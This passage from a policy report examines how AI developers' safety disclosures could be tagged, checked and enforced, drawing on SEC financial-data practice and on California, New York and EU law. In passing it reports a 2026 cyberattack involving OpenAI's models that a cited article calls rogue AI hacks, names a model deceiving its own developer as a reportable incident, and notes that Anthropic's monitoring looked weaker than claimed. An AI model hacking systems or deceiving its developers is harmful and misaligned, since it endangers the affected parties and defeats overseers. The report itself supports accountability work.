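or 3.1 percentage points. A score below about 68% would therefore need an explanation. An exaggeration of two points would usually go unnoticed, although the examiner could also re-mark the answers in the evidence file, which costs less than running the model again.

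The examiner also has to choose which results to check. Suppose a developer has inflated 6 of the 150 results in a card. An examiner who checks 20 at random has a 58% chance of picking at least one of the six. If only one result is inflated, the chance falls to 13%. Because random checks are likely to miss an isolated inflated result, the examiner should also check the results that matter most, such as a score just below a danger threshold.

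### Recording what somebody checked

It would be tempting to give each disclosure one assurance grade, from bronze to gold. But a card can have perfect tags and no evidence behind them, so a single grade would hide what the reader needs to know. The file should have a separate entry for each check:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tag check | All 150 facts, by an outside firm |
| Evidence check | 20 results, with 200 questions repeated for each |
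| Completeness check | Not done |
| What the examiner saw | Test logs, but no internal messages |
| The developer's rights | It could redact the findings but not veto them |
| Redactions | None that affected the conclusions |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a good precedent for the last entry. It states at the top, in one sentence, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Software could easily read that sentence as a field.

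### Cost, secrecy and independence

For most benchmarks, these checks add only modest expense, since repeating 200 of 2,500 questions costs about 8% as much as running the whole test. Developers will have a stronger objection to the cost of repeating trials in which people spend weeks attempting laboratory work with an AI's help. For those, the examiner would have to rely on the trial's records and interviews. A questionnaire costs even less, and METR reported that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its GPT-5 results weren't misleading. But these answers are also claims by the developer, so somebody should verify a few of them.

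Secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR now has access similar to an employee's.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing only conclusions isn't enough, because outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator did a good job and other companies can't copy safety methods they can't see. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She also argues that most companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

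She seems right about broad claims such as "very unlikely", but less so about a test score or a yes-or-no answer about whether outsiders tested a model. An examiner can verify those today, so a scheme could start with them while researchers work on the rest.

Where evidence has to stay secret, the evaluator could at least publish whether it supports or weakens the developer's claims. METR did this in October when it reported that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. Each redaction could also have a review date, as in incident reports, since much of what would help a competitor today will be common knowledge in two years. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence without seeing the first one's verdict. If the two disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was ambiguous.

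Gyges (2026) raises the objection about independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has over it.

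Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. That is sensible, but it doesn't address friendships. METR published some harsh criticism of Anthropic in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed it, so its ties to the company evidently haven't silenced it. We can't know whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher.

Financial auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. An AI scheme could avoid this by charging every developer a fee and having the scheme's operator choose the evaluator. It should also guarantee the evaluator access for a set period, so that a developer can't end a review that is going badly. But few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked for the developers or have friends who do. A strict ban on such ties might leave nobody qualified,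 so at first the operator may have to settle for disclosing those ties and assigning each evaluator to the developer they have the least connection with.

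## Enforcing accuracy: what regulators did and what AI laws allow

An evaluator who finds a wrong number can publish the finding, but usually only a regulator can make the developer correct it. The SEC has been able to act against badly tagged filings for more than 15 years, but its response has mostly been to write letters.

### The first years

The SEC's 2009 rule protected companies from most of the legal risk of tagging errors. For roughly a company's first two years of tagging, investors couldn't sue over the tagged file under the provisions that normally make companies liable for false statements in their filings. A company that tried in good faith to tag correctly, and fixed a mistake promptly after learning of it, wasn't liable for the mistake at all. This protection ended in October 2014. It never covered the printed report, so a company that invented its revenue was still liable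 for the false figure there.

The rule was stricter about missing files than inaccurate ones. A company that failed to submit its tagged data couldn't use a short form for selling new shares until it did, which could delay its fundraising. Tagging $100 million as $100 thousand had no such consequence.

In 2010 David Blaszkowsky, who ran the SEC's tagging programme, told the magazine CFO, "At this stage, it's not about rapping knuckles." He wanted to help filers get their tags right. This was reasonable, because the largest companies had just gone from tagging about 300 elements to tagging about 3,000, and both the SEC and XBRL US thought there were fewer errors than expected. But the words "at this stage" suggested that stricter enforcement would follow.

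### Reminders and comment letters

SEC staff then offered companies more help. They published reminders about common mistakes, such as wrong dates and scales, and sent comment letters to individual companies. A company has ten business days to answer a letter or propose another date. It can explain its choice, promise to improve future filings, or amend the old one. If the staff aren't satisfied, they write again, and the whole correspondence eventually appears on EDGAR.

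The letters can be very mild. XBRL International's *Data-quality corner* (2023) describes one sent to a small company, SmartMetric, in January 2022. The staff reminded it that companies of its size had been required to use Inline XBRL since the previous June, and told it to do so in future filings. Failing to tag some or all of the data was one of the most common problems raised in such letters, which is a little surprising more than ten years into the mandate.

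Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, called for better data in a November 2021 speech. According to Ho's *SEC Commissioner Crenshaw Urges Companies to Improve XBRL Tagging*, she mentioned material errors in revenue, net income and assets. She put the main responsibility on companies, and asked them to act on EDGAR's warnings and look at XBRL US's public list of filings with errors. She also wanted SEC staff to send comment letters about tagging as often as possible, and suggested that the SEC could consider requiring auditors to check more of the tags. Ho does not report any proposal for fines.

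In September 2023 the staff published the sample letter mentioned earlier, with comments they might send to any company. Besides custom tags, it covers companies that give their number of shares in full on the cover page but in thousands on the balance sheet, so the two tagged values differ by a factor of 1,000. The staff ask these companies to confirm that they will report the number consistently in future.

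A sample letter takes very little work and reaches every filer at once, including those the staff would never have had time to write to individually. Sample letters are a good idea for AI disclosures too, because the first few dozen mistakes will probably be the same ones repeated.

The SEC staff listed no fines for tagging errors in its December 2025 and June 2026 reports to Congress. Congress had asked for a summary of enforcement actions that came from using the data, so the staff didn't strictly have to include a fine for a bad tag, but it would be odd to leave one out. Judging by these reports, a company that makes a tagging error usually has to answer a letter and correct the tag. The main exception is filing-fee data, because EDGAR now suspends filings with errors in that data.

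### Using the data to catch other offences

The SEC has been tougher when it used tagged data to investigate matters other than the accuracy of the tags. The June report lists one such action from 2023 and four from October 2024, with none added since December.

The 2023 case was against the Colombian financial group Grupo Aval and its subsidiary Corficolombiana, over bribes connected with a road project. The four companies charged in 2024 were Avaya, Check Point, Mimecast and Unisys, which the SEC accused of misleading investors about how a large cyberattack had affected them. They paid penalties of $990,000 to $4 million. None of the five cases depended on whether the filings were tagged correctly.

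The SEC staff say these violations would have been significantly harder to find or pursue without machine-readable data. That is plausible, but the staff don't explain what the data revealed in any of the cases, and five actions are few for a programme that covers thousands of companies.

There is better evidence that tags help with routine supervision. In a master's thesis, *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?*, Xu (2024) examined whether Inline XBRL made the SEC more likely to send comment letters. The largest companies had to switch to the new format in June 2019, a year or two before everyone else. Xu compared how each group's chance of getting a letter changed from four quarters before the switch to four quarters after it.

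This design is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of large companies getting letters rises from 3% to 5%, and the share of smaller ones rises from 2% to 3%. The large companies' share would probably have risen by one percentage point anyway, as the smaller companies' did, so only the other point is attributed to the new format. This assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the new format, and Xu found no sign that their trends were diverging before the switch.

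The sample had 19,904 observations, each covering one company in one quarter, and about 2.5% of them led to a letter. Xu reports that the new format raised the probability of a letter by 52%. It is unclear what this means. If it is a relative increase, a company with a 2.5% chance would go to

0.025 × 1.52 = 0.038, or 3.8%.

But a footnote describes the figure as an absolute change, which would take the same company from 2.5% to 54.5%. The SEC obviously didn't write to companies about half of all filings. The model's coefficient of 1.074 gives a third answer, about 7%, because in this kind of model it multiplies the odds by e^1.074 ≈ 2.93.

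The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Xu also found an increase with a simpler model and with a method that focuses on the $700 million cutoff between the two groups, and found none when the test dated the switch two years early. The letters to the large companies covered more topics and arrived sooner. The effect also seemed larger in the SEC's busiest offices, as expected if tags save time, though the difference between offices was only weakly significant.

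Another explanation is that companies made mistakes in an unfamiliar format and got letters about them. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the letters contained more accounting questions as well as more non-accounting ones. The pandemic also began near the end of the period and may have affected large and small companies differently.

About 400 SEC staff handled this work in 2020, when the agency received 732,995 filings, or roughly 1,800 per person. An AI regulator might receive a few hundred documents a year, so tags would save it less time. Tags would help it more with finding a changed threshold in a long policy than with choosing which developers to examine.

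### Weak penalties or weak use?

The remaining errors may persist because nobody punishes them, or because too few people use the data for anyone to notice.

The first explanation has simple economics behind it. Suppose a second person's check of a filing costs $2,000 and would prevent one error. If the regulator notices 5% of such errors and fines companies $10,000 for each, the expected fine is

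0.05 × $10,000 = $500.

A company that cared only about money would skip the check. The regulator could change this by raising the fine above $40,000 or detecting more than 20% of errors. Without fines, even perfect detection wouldn't give this company a financial reason to check.

Errors still fell in the first years of the mandate, when companies faced the least legal risk, and again after the Data Quality Committee published its free checks. Fines did not cause these declines. Most companies seem willing to fix a mistake when someone points it out clearly and the fix is easy.

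The second explanation fits this better, because a company learns about its mistakes mainly from people or software that use the data. An investor who sees an absurd number can check the printed page, and a data vendor can correct its own copy. Neither has to tell the company, which may repeat the error next year. Foshag's finding that rule violations had little effect on investors also suggests that many of these errors don't bother anyone enough to make them complain.

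Weak use of the data doesn't fully explain the errors. If it did, the most popular figures should be nearly error-free, but Crenshaw mentioned errors in revenue and net income. A researcher could test whether use improves accuracy by checking if error rates are lower for the tags people look up most.

On this evidence, an AI disclosure scheme should fund feedback on mistakes before it funds punishment for them. But the SEC doesn't seem to have fined companies for bad tags, so its record can't show that fines would fail. Fines might work on the minority of companies that ignore every warning.

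### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. This should reduce the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, although the developer initially decides which changes are material. The developer also has to send the state's emergency office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

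Every developer covered by the law must publish a short report with each new model, listing its release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Much of this could go into tagged fields.

The law doesn't require tags, however. Its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the developer only has to post the information clearly on its website, and can put it anywhere in a system card. A developer that redacts something must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years, which would let the Attorney General compare it with the public one.

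The law's ban on false statements is narrow. It bars every covered developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban would probably cover a false result from a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but it usually wouldn't cover a false score on a general knowledge test.

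A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that printed 47.2% instead of 74.2% in the results of a biological weapons test would probably be protected if it had run the usual checks and missed the error. The statement would be harder to call reasonable if software had flagged the number before publication and the developer had ignored the warning. A scheme that keeps a record of its warnings would therefore help honest developers defend themselves and make carelessness easier to prove.

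Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A California Assembly analysis shows that late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for it.

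The law also doesn't say whether a wrong setting that spoils 30 scores in one table counts as one false statement or 30. Tagging would make it easy to count 30, which might discourage developers from tagging. A scheme should count mistakes by their cause, for penalties as well as for statistics.

### The OpenAI investigation

SB 53 faced its first serious test in September 2026. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation that month after a cyberattack involving OpenAI's models and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

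According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the attack, and its main sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The likely reason is the late amendments, which narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A break-in that injures nobody is generally reportable only if it causes over $1 billion of damage or the model deceives its own developer in a dangerous way.

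The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models and separately mentions monitoring the industry's compliance with California's laws. It doesn't present the subpoena as enforcement of SB 53, but that law could still become relevant because it requires OpenAI to follow its own framework and describe its compliance honestly even when an incident isn't reportable.

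In December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats several basic choices about SB 53 as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. A standard format would be easier to introduce now than after every developer has adopted its own.

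### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The changes brought it closer to California's law.

Under New York's AI safety law, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk. They will also have to file disclosure statements with the state, renew the statements every two years, and share the cost of the office that supervises developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An early draft would have made them hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement.

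Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the version of the Act agreed in December 2025, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. New York's attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public can't sue under the Act.

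New York may be the most promising of these places for tagged disclosures. The Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and a new office in the department will do this work (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). MultiState quotes a provision that lets the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which sounds broad enough to include a standard file format. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is probably used to structured reports.

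### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The public may get only a summary. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

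The Commission provides templates for the training summary, the technical documentation and the incident reports. These are more standardised than anything California requires, but they lack codes that would let software match one developer's answer to another's.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for negligent as well as intentional violations, and for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The delay to December 2027 applies to the separate duties for high-risk systems. The best-known action so far came from a developer, OpenAI, which filed the incident report even though it may not have been required to.

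| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework, and a report with each model | Safety framework | Summary of training content |
| Sent to the authorities | Incidents, and summaries of internal risk assessments | Incidents and disclosure statements | Incidents, and documentation on request |
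| Format | Any | The department may set one | Templates |
| False statements | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk or the framework, with a good-faith exemption | The attorney general can sue | Finable in information given to the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |

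For a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue. The EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times as much.

### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested that it might try to override such laws, and 24 attorneys general objected (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

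An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision. States have continued to pass AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on the most powerful models. Duball reports that companies have started to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from the president, and that the Federal Trade Commission is said to be investigating OpenAI and other developers.

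SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets California's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. A disclosure format should therefore not depend on any one of these laws. It could have a common set of fields, each marked with the laws that require it, so that a developer could keep using the same file if a court struck down one of the laws.

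### Five tools, from mildest to harshest

A regulator or the operator of a scheme could respond to a bad disclosure in several ways:

| Tool | For honest mistakes | For deception |
|---|---|---|
| Public error list | Very good | Weak, because a consistent lie passes the checks |
| Correction deadline | Very good | Useful mainly as a test of good faith |
| Rejection | Good for errors with no legitimate exception | Weak, for the same reason as the list |
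| Fine | Only when a developer ignores repeated warnings | Good, if it is large enough |
| Personal certification | Poor | Good |

The public list should show when each developer fixed each error, so that a quick correction improves the developer's record. People see the errors on XBRL US's list only if they choose to look at it, but an AI scheme could flag each error next to the wrong number, where every reader would see it.

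The SEC's deadline of ten business days seems about right for corrections. A shorter deadline would make sense if the error hides that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The developer should keep the old version online with a note, since readers may already have relied on that version.

Rejecting a file leaves the public with no disclosure while the developer fixes it, even if the model is already on sale. The table doesn't show this drawback.

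Fining developers for a first honest mistake would probably do harm, because it would encourage them to tag less, use vaguer wording, and stay quiet about errors they find themselves. A fine for missing the correction deadline is much safer, because by then the developer knows about the error. The maximum fine for deliberate lies should depend on revenue, as it does in Europe, because a developer about to sell shares or win a large contract might well risk a $1 million fine to hide a bad result.

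The hard part is telling mistakes from lies. The direction of the errors gives a clue. Honest mistakes should flatter a developer about half the time, so if 12 independent errors all make its models look safer, the chance of that happening by luck is

0.5¹² = 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

If the 12 errors come from only three separate mistakes, the chance that all of them would be flattering is 1 in 8, which is too high to prove anything. A lopsided record can also arise innocently, because staff recheck results that look bad more often than results that look good, so more of the flattering mistakes survive. A lopsided record is therefore enough reason to ask for the test logs, but not enough to impose a fine.

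Employees may be a better source of evidence than automatic checks, because someone who saw the real result can reveal a lie that those checks would miss. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

Personal certification comes from financial reporting. Since the Enron scandal, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company have had to sign a statement about the accuracy of its reports, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. The SEC left the tagged data out of these certifications. That was sensible, since a chief executive can hardly check the scale of every number, and the threat of prison would be out of proportion to an error like a missing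 zero.

An AI certification should also exclude the tags. A senior person could sign a short statement that, to their knowledge, the safety results in the document are real and the developer hasn't left out a result that would change its conclusions. The second part matters more, because omitting a bad result is easier than inventing a good one. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive would be a natural choice to sign it together. Signers would need access to every test, including abandoned ones, or the developer could choose someone who hadn't seen the bad results.
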